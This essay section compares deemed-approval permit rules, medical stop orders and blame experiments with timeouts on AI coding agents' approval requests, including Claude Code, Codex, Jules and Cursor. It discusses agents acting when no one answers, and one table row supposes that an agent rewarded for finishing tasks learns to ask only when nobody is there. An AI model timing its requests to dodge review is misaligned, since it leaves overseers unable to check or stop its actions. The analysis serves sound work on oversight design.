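Schueler and colleagues surveyed Dutch public bodies in the spring of 2013, and 253 of the 465 they approached took part. Asked whether deemed approval had made decisions faster, 30% said yes, 50% said no and 20% didn't know. The 68 bodies that had noticed an improvement gave these reasons, and could choose more than one:

| Reason for faster decisions | Share of the 68 bodies |
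|---|---|
| Staff were more alert to the deadline | 85% |
| It was part of a wider effort to improve service | 53% |
| The body introduced a monitoring system | 35% |
| The body appointed a case manager | 32% |
| The body appointed someone to watch deadlines | 19% |

Only about one in ten of the bodies that answered the question had noticed faster decisions and attributed them to a new monitoring system. The answers are also officials' impressions, not measured processing times. Many authorities were trying to improve their service anyway, and Schueler and colleagues credit the law with only part of the increased attention to deadlines.

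In interviews, officials said they worked to avoid tacit permits because they feared approving something harmful or contrary to policy. De Graaf and colleagues report that officials worried more about this than about the other penalty for lateness, a fine of at most 1,442 euros per case. The difference was smaller in the survey, where 38% of those with an opinion thought tacit permits had sped up decisions and 33% thought the fine had.

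More than half of the bodies had nevertheless let at least one permit through by missing a deadline. Most of these had done so between one and five times, though one reported more than 50 cases. We don't know how many applications each body received, so we can't say what share of deadlines they missed.

A better test might have come in January 2024, when a new Dutch planning law ended deemed approval for environmental permits. The law brought more activities under the short procedure, including some that European rules require an authority to assess before they begin. The government also thought deemed approval fitted badly with the wider discretion it was giving authorities. But Modderman, Pol and colleagues (2025), in *Onderzoek omgevingsvergunning*, found too little data to tell whether authorities now miss deadlines more often. The law had also shortened the deadlines for some permits,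 so even good data would have been hard to interpret.

According to their interviews, some permit officers had adapted to the old rule by starting earlier on applications that looked complicated and giving priority to those close to the deadline. Most officers said they wanted to decide on time anyway, and many welcomed the end of deemed approval because a careful decision sometimes takes longer. Applicants were less pleased, since they no longer knew when they would get an answer. Yet some had always preferred an explicit permit, because an authority or a court could overturn a tacit one.

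### Refusals and paused clocks

An official who is running out of time can also prevent a tacit permit by refusing the application. Some respondents to the 2013 survey said that authorities had become quicker to refuse, and de Graaf and colleagues describe authorities refusing as a precaution when a deadline was close. The applicant then has to file an objection to get the permit. Twelve years later, permit officers told Modderman and colleagues that strict deadlines had sometimes led to refusals they didn't want, because they had no time to help the applicant fix the plan. The practice is well documented, but none of these studies measured how often it happened.

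Even a modest number of such refusals could change the rule's effect. Suppose an authority receives 100 applications, 10 of them bad, and has time to review 80. If the other 20 are typical and become tacit permits, the authority lets through two bad applications and 18 good ones. If officials instead refuse all 20 just before the deadline, they block the 18 good applications along with the two bad ones. Silence still legally means yes, but the result is the same as under halt-by-default, except that the file now contains 20 refusals that appear to follow a review.

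A user leaving the office at six could do this to the agent's request about the customer table. They don't have half an hour to check the code and they know the deletion will go ahead at 6:30, so they click no. That is probably the right choice. But the agent may treat an explicit no differently from a timeout, for example by abandoning the migration instead of asking again in the morning. An approval request could offer "not now" as a separate answer.

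When Dutch authorities were about to miss a deadline, they asked the applicant to withdraw the application and resubmit it, which started a new period. De Graaf and colleagues note that applicants often agreed, partly because they wanted a real decision.

Officials can also stop the clock by asking for missing information. They often need it to assess an application, but Schueler and colleagues found that authorities were increasingly making such requests improperly to gain time. The time gained depends on whether the clock pauses or restarts. A document on the North Carolina General Assembly's website describes a type of water permit that counts as approved after 90 days without a decision. If the application is incomplete, the 90 days begin when the missing information arrives.

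If an official asks for a document on day 80 and receives it on day 100, North Carolina's rule moves the deadline to day 190. Dutch law only pauses the clock, so ten days would remain and the deadline would be day 110. California limits late requests in another way. In a legal memo, the California Water Boards (2013) explain that once an agency has accepted an application as complete, it can't later decide the application is incomplete.

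An agent's user can run into the same problem. At 6:25 they might ask the agent which programs read from the table. If the clock keeps running, the agent could delete the table while the user is reading the answer, so a question from the user should at least pause the timeout.

### Treatments that end unless someone renews them

Hospitals use *stop orders*, which end a treatment at a set time, or when a set condition no longer holds, unless someone decides to continue it. They exist because a treatment can easily outlast its purpose. A doctor has to decide to start a drug or insert a catheter, but either can then continue for days without another decision.

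*A pre and post intervention study to reduce unnecessary urinary catheter use* describes an order sheet used on the general medical wards of a large teaching hospital. For a few listed reasons, such as comfort at the end of life, the catheter stayed in. For others, such as measuring urine output in a critically ill patient, it stayed in but staff reassessed it after 48 hours. If no listed reason applied, staff removed it. Removal had its own risks, so they then monitored the patient's urine output for six hours and did a bladder scan if there was none.

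Mark Loeb and colleagues tested a stop order in a randomized trial, published in 2008, among 692 patients with urinary catheters at three hospitals in Ontario. Half received usual care, and the other half had a prewritten order to remove the catheter if they didn't meet specified criteria.

| Outcome | Stop order compared with usual care |
|---|---|
| Days of inappropriate catheter use | 1.69 fewer per patient |
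| Total days with a catheter | 1.34 fewer per patient |
| Urinary tract infection | 19.0% compared with 20.2% |
| Catheter put back in | 8.6% compared with 7.0% |

The reductions in catheter use were statistically significant, but the differences in infections and reinsertions were not. The order clearly ended a lot of unnecessary treatment. It is less certain whether it made patients healthier, because the trial was too small to rule out either a worthwhile reduction in infections or a modest increase.

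Reinsertion is this trial's closest measure of treatments that ended by mistake, and the small difference is reassuring. But it is usually obvious within hours if a patient still needs a catheter. If a stop order ends a course of antibiotics or a blood thinner too soon, the harm may take days to appear and may be hard to trace to the missing renewal. The catheter result is therefore weak evidence of how safe it is to let other treatments lapse.

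The trial also tested more than silence, because someone had to compare each patient with the criteria. Some of the benefit may have come from having a written list. For an agent, the equivalent would be a harness that closes a request at the timeout only after checking whether halting would break something, such as a half-finished migration of customer records.

Stop orders fit an agent's standing permissions better than a single request. A user who lets an agent delete files without asking, to get through one busy afternoon, may leave that permission in place for a year. If the permission expired after 48 hours unless renewed, a user who forgot about it would be left with the safer setting. The risk is that people would renew it without thinking, as a doctor might renew every prescription on a list.

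### A deadline that approves nothing

Deemed approval combines a deadline with a rule that silence means yes. The FDA has deadlines for deciding whether a new drug can go on sale, but missing one doesn't approve the drug, so its experience helps show what a deadline does without that rule. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported in 2008 that the FDA promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. No law required it to meet the deadline. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

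That article summarized a 2008 study in which Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched in the last two months before the deadline. Drugs approved in those months were more likely to have safety problems later. In the original analysis, their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times those of drugs approved at other times. Companies rarely withdraw drugs, though, so the estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

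FDA staff replied in the same journal that the study contained errors and reached a conclusion the agency's own data didn't support. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data but stood by the link between last-minute approvals and later safety problems. That link could also arise because drugs with borderline evidence may take reviewers right up to the deadline, and might have caused more problems however long the review had lasted. The bunching of approvals just before the deadline is therefore firmer evidence of the deadline's effect than the safety record is.

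Bunching alone shows that a clock can change when reviewers decide, even if silence approves nothing. An official had to sign each approval, so unlike some outcomes in White and colleagues' two-second experiments, these can't have come from people simply running out of time. Halt-by-default might also lead to rushed approvals if a manager measures how quickly people answer, or if a user knows the agent will stop for the night at 6:30. Wait-for-answer removes the timeout, but the user may still feel pressure from a deadline of their own.

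### What might carry over to AI approvals

The table separates what researchers have documented in these institutions from what is only plausible for people supervising AI agents.

| Adaptation | Evidence from agencies and hospitals | Plausible equivalent with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier triage | Some Dutch permit officers described it | Users deal first with risky requests that are about to proceed |
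| New monitoring or staff | A minority of Dutch bodies reported it | A company puts someone on call to answer requests |
| Precautionary refusal | Dutch officials reported it, but nobody counted cases | Users click no because they lack time to check |
| Stopping or restarting the clock | Dutch authorities did both, sometimes improperly | Users ask a question or tell the agent to try again later |
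| Deciding just before the deadline | FDA approvals bunched there | Users approve a batch of requests before going home |
| Routine renewal | Plausible for stop orders, but the catheter trial didn't test it | Users extend expiring permissions without reviewing them |
| Stalling by applicants | Some Dutch respondents reported it | An agent that training rewards for finishing tasks learns to ask when nobody is there |

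An agent's user may find it easier than an official does to refuse as a precaution, because the user only has to click, while a Dutch authority has to give reasons for a refusal and may have to defend it in court. But the user wants the migration finished, whereas an official gains little from approving a stranger's building. A user who is short of time may therefore be more inclined to click yes than the Dutch evidence suggests, especially if they expect others to blame the agent for any mistake.

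Reviewers can triage earlier only if they see several requests in advance and can choose among them. Permit officers can do this because they have weeks and a list of open files. A user whose agent sends one request at a time, with a thirty-minute timeout, has nothing to sort. A company that wants this benefit would have to make the agent submit its risky actions for approval well before it needs the answers.

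## Experiments and law on who is responsible for silence

Dutch permit officials tried to avoid tacit permits partly because they feared letting something harmful through. An AI agent's user may worry less. If the agent deletes the customer table at 6:30 and the billing job later fails, the user can say they never approved the deletion. Whether that excuse works depends on how people judge harm caused by staying silent, and on what the law expects of the person who was supposed to be watching.

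### How people judge harm from silence

*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm from inaction less severely than equal harm from action. *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) demonstrated it with a story in which John, a club tennis player, is about to face the professional Ivan Lendl in a tournament final. At dinner the night before, John knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it unprompted and John says nothing. Either way, Ivan gets a stomach ache and John wins, as he had hoped.

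Of 57 students, 37 rated John's silence as less immoral than recommending the dressing. As imagined jurors, 34 would have made John pay more for recommending it, and 14 would have made him pay the same. Causation seems to explain much of the difference. Of the 26 students who showed the bias and gave a clear answer about causes, 22 said they judged John less harshly for keeping quiet because he then did less to cause the illness.

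Each student read all the endings side by side, which may have prompted them to look for a difference. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, showed 313 Americans only one ending of each story, and John still seemed about 0.45 standard deviations more immoral when he acted than when he did nothing. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 21 samples and also found a gap of 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). With a gap of that size, a random person judging the action would be harsher than a random person judging the omission about 62% of the time. The combined data showed some signs of publication bias, but the effect remained after most corrections for it. People therefore judge silence somewhat more leniently on average, but a reviewer can't count on that.

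People may judge silence less leniently when it comes from someone whose job is to review. *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions* (Haidt and Baron, 1996) found that people judged harmful acts and omissions more similarly when the person's role carried more responsibility. If a company assigns someone to check an AI agent's requests, colleagues might judge that person's silence almost as harshly as an approval.

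John also knew what would happen and wanted it to happen. A user who has left the office may not know that the request exists, and blaming them less for that reason isn't a bias. The experiments are more relevant to a user who saw the request and let it time out.

### Letting a timer run out

An experiment in *The Omission Strategy* (DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban, 2011) closely resembled a proceed-by-default timeout. One player received a dollar, and a second player had 15 seconds to choose whether to take 10 or 90 cents of it. If the time ran out, a program took the whole dollar, destroyed 15 cents and gave the second player the remaining 85. Letting the timer expire therefore left both players worse off than if the second player had taken 90 cents.

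When nobody could punish the takers, 28% of them let the timer expire. This rose to 51% when a third player could fine them up to 30 cents. Fines were lower for letting the timer expire, averaging 14.4 cents, than for taking 90 cents, which averaged 20.8 cents. In a follow-up, takers could get the 85 cents they had received when the timer expired only by actively choosing it, and the average fine was 29.9 cents. The players who lost their money saw no significant difference in wrongness between letting the timer expire and taking 90 cents.

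DeScioli and colleagues conclude that omission is a strategy people use to avoid punishment, rather than an error. A reviewer who wants the migration finished but has doubts about the deletion could do the same. Under proceed-by-default, they can let the migration finish by staying silent, without explicitly approving the deletion, though that difference may not matter to the customers who receive the wrong bills.

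In the earlier model of reading, a reviewer who expected half as much blame for silence as for approval read only under halt-by-default. These fines suggest a smaller discount for silence, about 31%. In that model, the effort of reading is 15, and reading reduces the reviewer's expected blame by about 20 under halt-by-default but only about 14 under proceed-by-default, so the reviewer still reads only under halt-by-default. If the harm were 5,000 instead of 2,000, they would read under both rules. Blame matters most for requests that are barely worth reading, and the 31% is only a rough estimate because it comes from a game played for cents.

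A veto can also attract blame, because clicking no is an action. Ritov and Baron's *Status-quo and omission biases* used scenarios in which something would change unless a person acted to prevent it. People still preferred inaction, and they reacted more strongly to bad outcomes caused by action. A user who vetoes the deletion and delays the migration might therefore expect more criticism than one who lets an equally harmful mistake through.

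### Passing the decision to someone else

Approval requests also involve whoever decided to have a reviewer and set the timeout rule. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied what happens to blame when one person hands a decision to another. Groups of four students in Zurich divided 20 points. The first player could choose a fair split of 5 points each, choose an unfair split that gave the first and second players 9 each and the other two 1 each, or let the second player decide between them. Afterward, one of the other two could give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the rest of the group.

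| How the unfair split came about | Average deduction from first player | Average deduction from second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| First player delegated, and second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| First player delegated to a die, and the die selected it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating moved most of the punishment to the person who made the final choice. The first players seem to have expected this, because 56% delegated when punishment was possible and only 17% when it wasn't. In a ten-round version, the punishers didn't become harsher toward delegators, and delegation became more common.

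Delegating to a die reduced punishment less. In that version, first players lost 4.64 points for choosing the unfair split directly and about a third less for using the die. They escaped some of the blame even though they had accepted a 40% risk of an unfair result and nobody else had made a choice.

Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a measure that divides responsibility among people in proportion to how much each person's choice raised the probability of the bad outcome, and assigns none to chance. Responsibility measured this way predicted punishment better than the other motives they tested.

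### How each timeout rule may move blame

Applying that measure to approval timeouts is an inference, because the players in Zurich had no timeout and no AI agent. Suppose a requested deletion is harmful, and a company is equally likely to choose proceed-by-default or halt-by-default. Reviewers fail to stop 80% of harmful deletions under proceed-by-default, and approve 40% of them under halt-by-default. Before anyone has chosen anything, the probability that the deletion goes ahead is 60%. (These numbers are invented.)

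If the company chooses proceed-by-default, it raises the probability from 60% to 80%, and the reviewer's silence raises it to 100%. Each adds 20 points, so they share the responsibility equally, though omission bias would probably reduce the reviewer's half. If the reviewer never saw the request, their silence is more like the roll of a die, and the measure assigns all the responsibility to the company. The die experiment suggests that people wouldn't put all the blame on the company, so some of it might fall on no one.

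If the company chooses halt-by-default, it lowers the probability to 40%. The reviewer's yes then adds 60 points, which makes the reviewer fully responsible under the measure. That responsibility could plausibly make reviewers careful, but it could also make them refuse good requests if colleagues notice a harmful deletion more than a late migration. If the reviewer has no practical way to judge the request, recording their name in the log may do little except give others someone to blame.

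### Sharing blame with an AI

People might also blame the agent itself, and so blame everyone else less. The evidence is mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites one experiment in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both had made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

Three experiments from 2026 involved people working with AI systems. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,800 people to judge a mistake by a two-member team handling bank loans. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined being that human themselves. They saw the AI as less autonomous, which statistically accounted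 for the effect. The studies were about teammates, though, and a reviewer who only answers requests may seem less involved than a teammate.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) used stories about a human and an AI involved in hacking bank accounts. When one ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants blamed the human more, whether the human gave the order or followed it. When one asked only for money and the other decided to hack banks to get it, participants put more blame on whoever did the hacking, even if it was the AI.

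The request about the customer table could resemble either story. If the user asked for a migration and the agent proposed the deletion, it remains the agent's idea unless the user approves it, which makes it look more like the user's order. Approving might therefore shift much of the blame to the user, even if they understood no more about the table than before.

How responsible people feel also depends on the choices they have. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI offered them six, four, two or one of six possible actions, and they could also reject everything. In the last emergency, every available action led to a crash. People offered only one action felt less responsible for the crash than the others, but feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among those offered two, four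 or six.

An approval request resembles the one-option version because the user can accept or reject the agent's proposal. But rejecting the deletion saves the table, whereas rejecting everything didn't help the drone, and participants did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. An approval request may therefore preserve a sense of responsibility if the user has a workable alternative, such as keeping the old table for another month. It is less likely to do so if rejecting the proposal only stops the project.

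### Moral crumple zones and liability sponges

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a situation where the nearest human operator is blamed for a failure they had little control over. This protects the system and the organization behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A user who had thirty minutes to check another team's code, and whose name is next to "approved", could easily end up in this position.

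The related legal argument is that an overseer can become a *liability sponge*, someone whose main function is to absorb legal responsibility. A company gives a person the formal final decision in an automated process but not the time or information to make it well, so they approve nearly everything. When something goes wrong, the company points to the approval as evidence that a human was in control. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people programming with AI agents, supports part of this argument. It found that users can keep formal responsibility without understanding the task well enough to exercise it, and concluded that leaving final approval to them isn't enough.

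The argument is weaker when it comes to who pays. In many countries, employers must compensate people for harm that employees negligently cause at work, so a company often can't avoid paying by naming a reviewer. But the reviewer can still lose their job, and the company may have less reason to fix the agent if everyone accepts that the reviewer was careless. A freelancer or a small customer who approves an action may have no employer to pay for the harm.

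Proceed-by-default doesn't prevent any of this. The company can say that the reviewer had thirty minutes to object and didn't, even if the reviewer was on a train. But the company would find it harder to show that the reviewer had decided anything, unless the harness recorded the timeout as the user's choice.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires *providers*, the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. Stopping an agent immediately may not be safe if it is halfway through moving customer records.

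Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a mismatch because the provider must enable awareness, but the bias appears in the workplace of the *deployer*, the organization using the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. Laux and Ruschemeier add that automation bias would be difficult to prove because it is often unclear what an unbiased overseer would have decided.

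These rules apply only to high-risk systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists recruitment agents, but not coding agents, as high-risk. Article 14 would therefore probably not cover the customer table case, but it would cover an agent that screens job applicants and sends rejections at 6:30 unless a recruiter objects.

The Act originally applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The requirements would then apply no later than December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Companies can no longer rely on the 2024 text alone for these dates and need to check the amended Act.

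Article 14 has no general rule for unanswered requests. It requires that people be able to override and stop the system, and an agent that proceeds unless vetoed can allow both during the veto window. Arguably, this isn't effective oversight if the provider knows nobody will be watching, but the text doesn't settle the point.

Under the EU AI Act, if AI identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as an image of their face, the deployer can't act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so silence from either of them blocks the action. EU or national law can make exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

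Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that requirements for a stop button rarely specify who is accountable if nobody acts in time. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell on an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Any of them could have stopped the escalator, but it was nobody's job in particular. A company that sends its AI agent's approval requests to a channel with ten people could have the same problem.

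### Holding the rule-setter responsible

A company can decide in advance that whoever chose the timeout rule is responsible for what happens under it. A developer who changes Agno's timeout setting from `cancel` to `approve` has acted, and could have foreseen that some requests would go unanswered. If one of those requests leads to a deletion, the developer can't claim to have merely let it happen.

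Responsibility is less clear when a product's original setting is to proceed if the reviewer doesn't respond. A manager who never opened the settings has also done nothing, and may receive the same leniency as a silent reviewer. The company can avoid this by requiring a named person to approve the timeout rule for each type of action, even if that person keeps the original setting.

Making the rule-setter responsible for everything could also give reviewers less reason to read requests. A better division would make the rule-setter responsible for requests nobody saw and have reviewers share responsibility for those they had a fair chance to stop. This division fits a psychological model of blame summarized in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, in which blame for unintended harm depends on whether someone had a duty to prevent it and could have done so.

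To apply that division after the billing job fails, an investigator would need more than a list of approvals.

| What the investigator needs to know | Record that would help |
|---|---|
| Who decided that silence would permit deletions | The name, date and reason for each decision to change or keep the timeout rule |
| Who had a duty to check this request | A schedule showing who was on duty |
| Whether that person could have stopped it | When the request reached them, when they opened it and when the timeout expired |
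| Whether they could have recognized the danger | A copy of the request as it appeared on their screen |
| Whether anyone made a decision | Separate entries for a yes, a no and a timeout |

If the records show that the user opened the request at 6:05, saw a warning about the billing job and did nothing, the user shares responsibility with whoever set the rule. If the request arrived after the user had left and nobody else was on duty, whoever set the rule is solely responsible.

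## How deployed AI agents treat an unanswered request

Companies that sell AI agents have already had to decide what an agent does when a user doesn't answer a request. In July 2026, Anthropic changed this behavior for one kind of request without announcing it. Product documentation, release notes and user complaints show what companies built and how some users reacted. They can't show how often timeouts did harm, because users whose agent guessed correctly have little reason to post about it.

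The rule often depends on whether the agent wants approval for a plan, an answer to a question or permission for a particular action.

### Plans that approve themselves

Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition, searches the user's code when it receives a task and often proposes a plan. According to Cognition's *Interactive Planning*, Devin then waits thirty seconds for feedback and goes ahead if it gets none. Users can change this in the settings, or click "Wait for my approval" to make Devin wait.

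Thirty seconds is enough time to notice that Devin has completely misunderstood the task, but not to check a detailed plan. Cognition encourages users to follow the plan's links into the code before approving it, and recommends the waiting option for complex tasks. Users who want to check the code have to choose this option first, so they must judge whether the task is complex before they have studied the plan. The option doesn't help users who have already left, because they aren't there to click the button.

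Jules, Google's coding agent, also shows a plan before it writes code. If the user navigates away, Jules will "eventually auto-approve the plan" on a timer, so users needn't "babysit" it, according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. Google doesn't say there how long the timer runs. The rule matters most for users who have stopped looking at the plan, who are also the least likely to reject it before the timer runs out.

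In January 2026, Google added a second agent to Jules to review plans that no human has to approve. *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports that this agent, which criticizes and refines each plan before Jules runs any code, reduced task failure rates by 9.5%. If 20 tasks in 100 failed before and the reduction is relative, about 18 would fail now. Google doesn't give the starting rate, the number of tasks or its definition of a failure, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

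The critic provides a second check, but Google built both agents, so they may miss the same problems. The critic is also better able to detect a plan that won't work than one the user didn't want. For example, it could search for programs that still read from the old customer table, but it could find out that the finance team needs the table for an audit next month only if someone had written that down where it could look.

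A bad plan may do limited damage in Jules, because Jules works on a copy of the user's code in a virtual machine. The user will often lose time but can still reject the result. This is a reasonable argument for letting plans proceed, but it is weaker if the agent can reach a live database.

### Sixty seconds to answer a question

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a tool called AskUserQuestion to ask the user multiple-choice questions during a task, such as which of two designs to follow. Until July 2026, the agent waited for the user to answer. From version 2.1.198 on, it continued if nobody had answered within 60 seconds. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026), a page on a site that tracks software releases, dates that version to July 1 and lists new controls for users who are away from the keyboard.

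On July 17, the developer Olaf Alders published an analysis that traced the change through the program's code. nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026) summarizes his findings. For the first 40 seconds, a question looked just like one that would wait forever, and a countdown appeared only for the last 20 seconds. If the user had answered only some parts of a multi-part question, the timeout submitted those answers and left the model to guess the rest.

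Anthropic's changelog for the new version had 30 entries, and none mentioned the timer, though earlier changelogs had mentioned AskUserQuestion 15 times. Aleksey Nogin reported the behavior on Anthropic's GitHub bug tracker on July 2, and within an hour another user had found an undocumented variable that controlled the timer. The report collected 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments, so plenty of people objected, but the counts don't measure what share of users they were.

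Anthropic reversed the default about two days later, in version 2.1.200. It wrote in the release note that questions "no longer auto-continue by default" and that users can opt in to a timeout. The timeout can be one, five or ten minutes, and Claude Code waits if the user doesn't set one.

Some users ran into the timer after that. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again*, a blog post from July 9, 2026, describes Claude Code answering its own questions three times in a day while the writer was still thinking. The post recommends setting the timeout to "never", which requires version 2.1.200 or later. But "never" was already the default in that version, so the writer had probably been running an older one, and updating would have been enough.

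Accounts differ on what Claude Code does when the time runs out. Tsukuboshi (2026) writes in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* that it adopts whichever option is selected on screen at that moment. In the code that nocode.tech quotes, the model instead receives a message that the user may be away, with the instruction "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far." The quoted code is better evidence for the July 1 version, because Tsukuboshi was describing the optional timer in 2.1.200, which may work differently. Anthropic's release note doesn't settle the question.

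A user deciding whether to answer can see the result of not answering only if the timeout adopts the selected option. If the model decides instead, it might do something that wasn't on the list.

### Why questions got a timer

Thariq Shihipar, the Anthropic engineer who built AskUserQuestion, wrote on Hacker News that he made the change because users had told him questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs. He said feedback inside Anthropic was good, but accepted that the timer should have been opt-in and listed in the changelog. He had never meant AskUserQuestion to be a safety gate, but said he now realized that some people used it as one.

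Anthropic's staff may have been unrepresentative of its customers. Willison's (2026) notes, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, report that an AI assistant in Slack now lands 65% of the team's product engineering changes. People who work this way probably leave agents unattended more than most customers do, and lose more time when an agent stops to ask something.

Thariq was trying to solve a real problem, though. Alders himself told Thariq about leaving jobs he expected to run for hours and returning to find that Claude had stopped at an early question. Suppose a user starts an eight-hour job at bedtime and the agent asks a question five minutes later. If the agent waits for an answer, almost nothing has happened by morning. If it proceeds and guesses right, the job is finished. If it guesses wrong, the user starts again in the morning, when most of the work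 would have started anyway, but loses the money spent on the night's computing and has to undo the agent's work.

That makes proceeding attractive when the work is easy to undo, but less so as the number of questions grows. An agent that guesses right 80% of the time has only a 33% chance of getting five separate questions all right. The work can also be harder to undo than expected. One user in the discussion with Thariq pointed out that Claude Code doesn't commit the user's files to version control when it stops for an answer, so an agent that carries on could overwrite work that exists nowhere else. Another user had deleted the wrong project and rebuilt the lost work from the agent's chat history, so some of these losses are recoverable.

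The objections to the length of the timer were more convincing than the objections to having one. One user described looking up the answer in documentation on a second monitor, then turning back to find that Claude Code had moved on. It had treated them as absent while they were at their desk working on the question. The results from White and colleagues suggest that a time limit should be shown from the start, but Claude Code gave users no warning for the first 40 seconds.

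Some users defended the change. One thought that models were good enough to pick an option themselves and that users could correct them later, which makes it easier to run many agents at once. Another argued that anyone who depended on a question to prevent a disaster needed better protection, because nothing forces Claude to ask, and it won't ask about a danger it doesn't recognize.

Although its headline refers to approved actions, the nocode.tech article confirms that the timer applied only to AskUserQuestion, not to permission prompts or plan approval. But it also notes that many teams let their agents deploy software without asking, or turn off permission prompts altogether. For those teams, a question may be the last point at which a person can step in.

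This could go wrong with the customer table. Suppose the agent asks, "Should I delete the old table now or keep it for a month?" If an allow rule already covers database commands, the harness won't request permission for the deletion. After 60 seconds without an answer, the model decides to delete the table and does so. The question was formally about timing, but an answer would have been the only permission a person gave for the deletion.

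### A deadline set by the model

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has a timer, but the model decides whether to use it. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026) explains that when the model asks a question, it can set a time in milliseconds in an optional field called `autoResolutionMs`, after which the program showing the question may resolve it. Mercer is a pen name at Aident, a company that sells tools for connecting agents to other services, but the description draws on OpenAI's documentation. The article is about questions in Codex's planning mode that resolve after 60 seconds. As of July 31, 2026, users were still asking OpenAI for a setting to turn this off.

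Here the agent itself chooses how long a person has to stop it from continuing, whereas a developer or company sets the deadline in the proceed-by-default rules described in earlier sections. A user can write a standing instruction telling Codex to leave the field out. Mercer found mixed reports of whether that works, and suggests adding a *hook*, a small program that deletes the field before the question appears. The hook doesn't depend on the model following an instruction, although an update to Codex could break it.

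Disabling the question tool is a worse solution. Codex might then guess without asking, which is proceed-by-default with no veto window at all.

According to *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026), test versions of Codex from September 2026 post a question and keep working while it stays open. The user sees a count of pending questions and can answer them in any order. A new question shows a countdown that disappears when the user opens it, so the agent doesn't treat someone who is working on an answer as absent. Claude Code's July timer lacked that protection, at least for a user who left to look something up.

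An open question of this kind suits a job whose parts don't depend on each other. The agent in the migration example could copy customer records all evening while it waited for an answer about the old table. If the next step depends on the answer, the agent has to stop or guess, and a late answer may mean undoing several hours of work. The model has to work out which steps depend on which questions, and may get this wrong.

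### When a dropped connection counts as an answer

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. In spring 2026, its agents sometimes carried on after asking a question, even though the user had neither answered nor skipped it. Baillie (2026), in *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, reported that the agent received the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have", which was the same message it received when a user clicked Skip.

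To find the cause, Baillie left eight sets of questions unanswered and timed how long each one lasted.

| Questions on the screen | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Four, with one answer each | 2 h 35 min | 1 h 39 min |
| Two, with one answer each | 18 min | 2 h 20 min |
| One long question | 21 min | 2 h 19 min |
| Four, with several answers allowed | 3 h 17 min | 2 h 3 min |

Another set of questions closed after only about 44 seconds. The delay didn't depend on the number or type of questions. Two of the eight sets closed while Baillie was using the computer. Once, a question closed while Baillie was filling in the answers, which apparently never reached the agent.

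A Cursor staff member confirmed the bug. While a question was open, the editor kept a connection to Cursor's servers. If the connection sat idle too long and dropped, the editor closed the question with an empty result, which the software turned into the skip message. Cursor therefore had an unintended rule of proceeding by default, with a timeout that depended on the network.

A user who deliberately skips a question has seen it and is content to let the agent choose, but a dropped connection is no evidence of what the user wants. The agent could not tell the two apart, even if the question was whether to delete files. Another Cursor user woke a sleeping computer to find the questions still on the screen, although the transcript already recorded that "the user skipped" and the agent had changed the files. Answering at that point could leave the agent's tab stuck, as if it were still running.

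Since version 3.10, Cursor has kept a question open when the connection drops, which removes the known cause of skips being reported without a click. Baillie had asked for a separate message to distinguish a timeout from a skip. That would still have been a useful precaution, because if another fault produces an empty result, the agent could again be told that the user skipped. Another Cursor user, in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, wanted the editor to accept late answers or at least tell people that it hadn't sent them.

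Claude Code's July timer failed differently. The model received an accurate message that nobody had responded, so it could at least have chosen the option that was easiest to reverse. The user, however, didn't know about the timer. In Cursor, the user also had no warning, and the model had false information.

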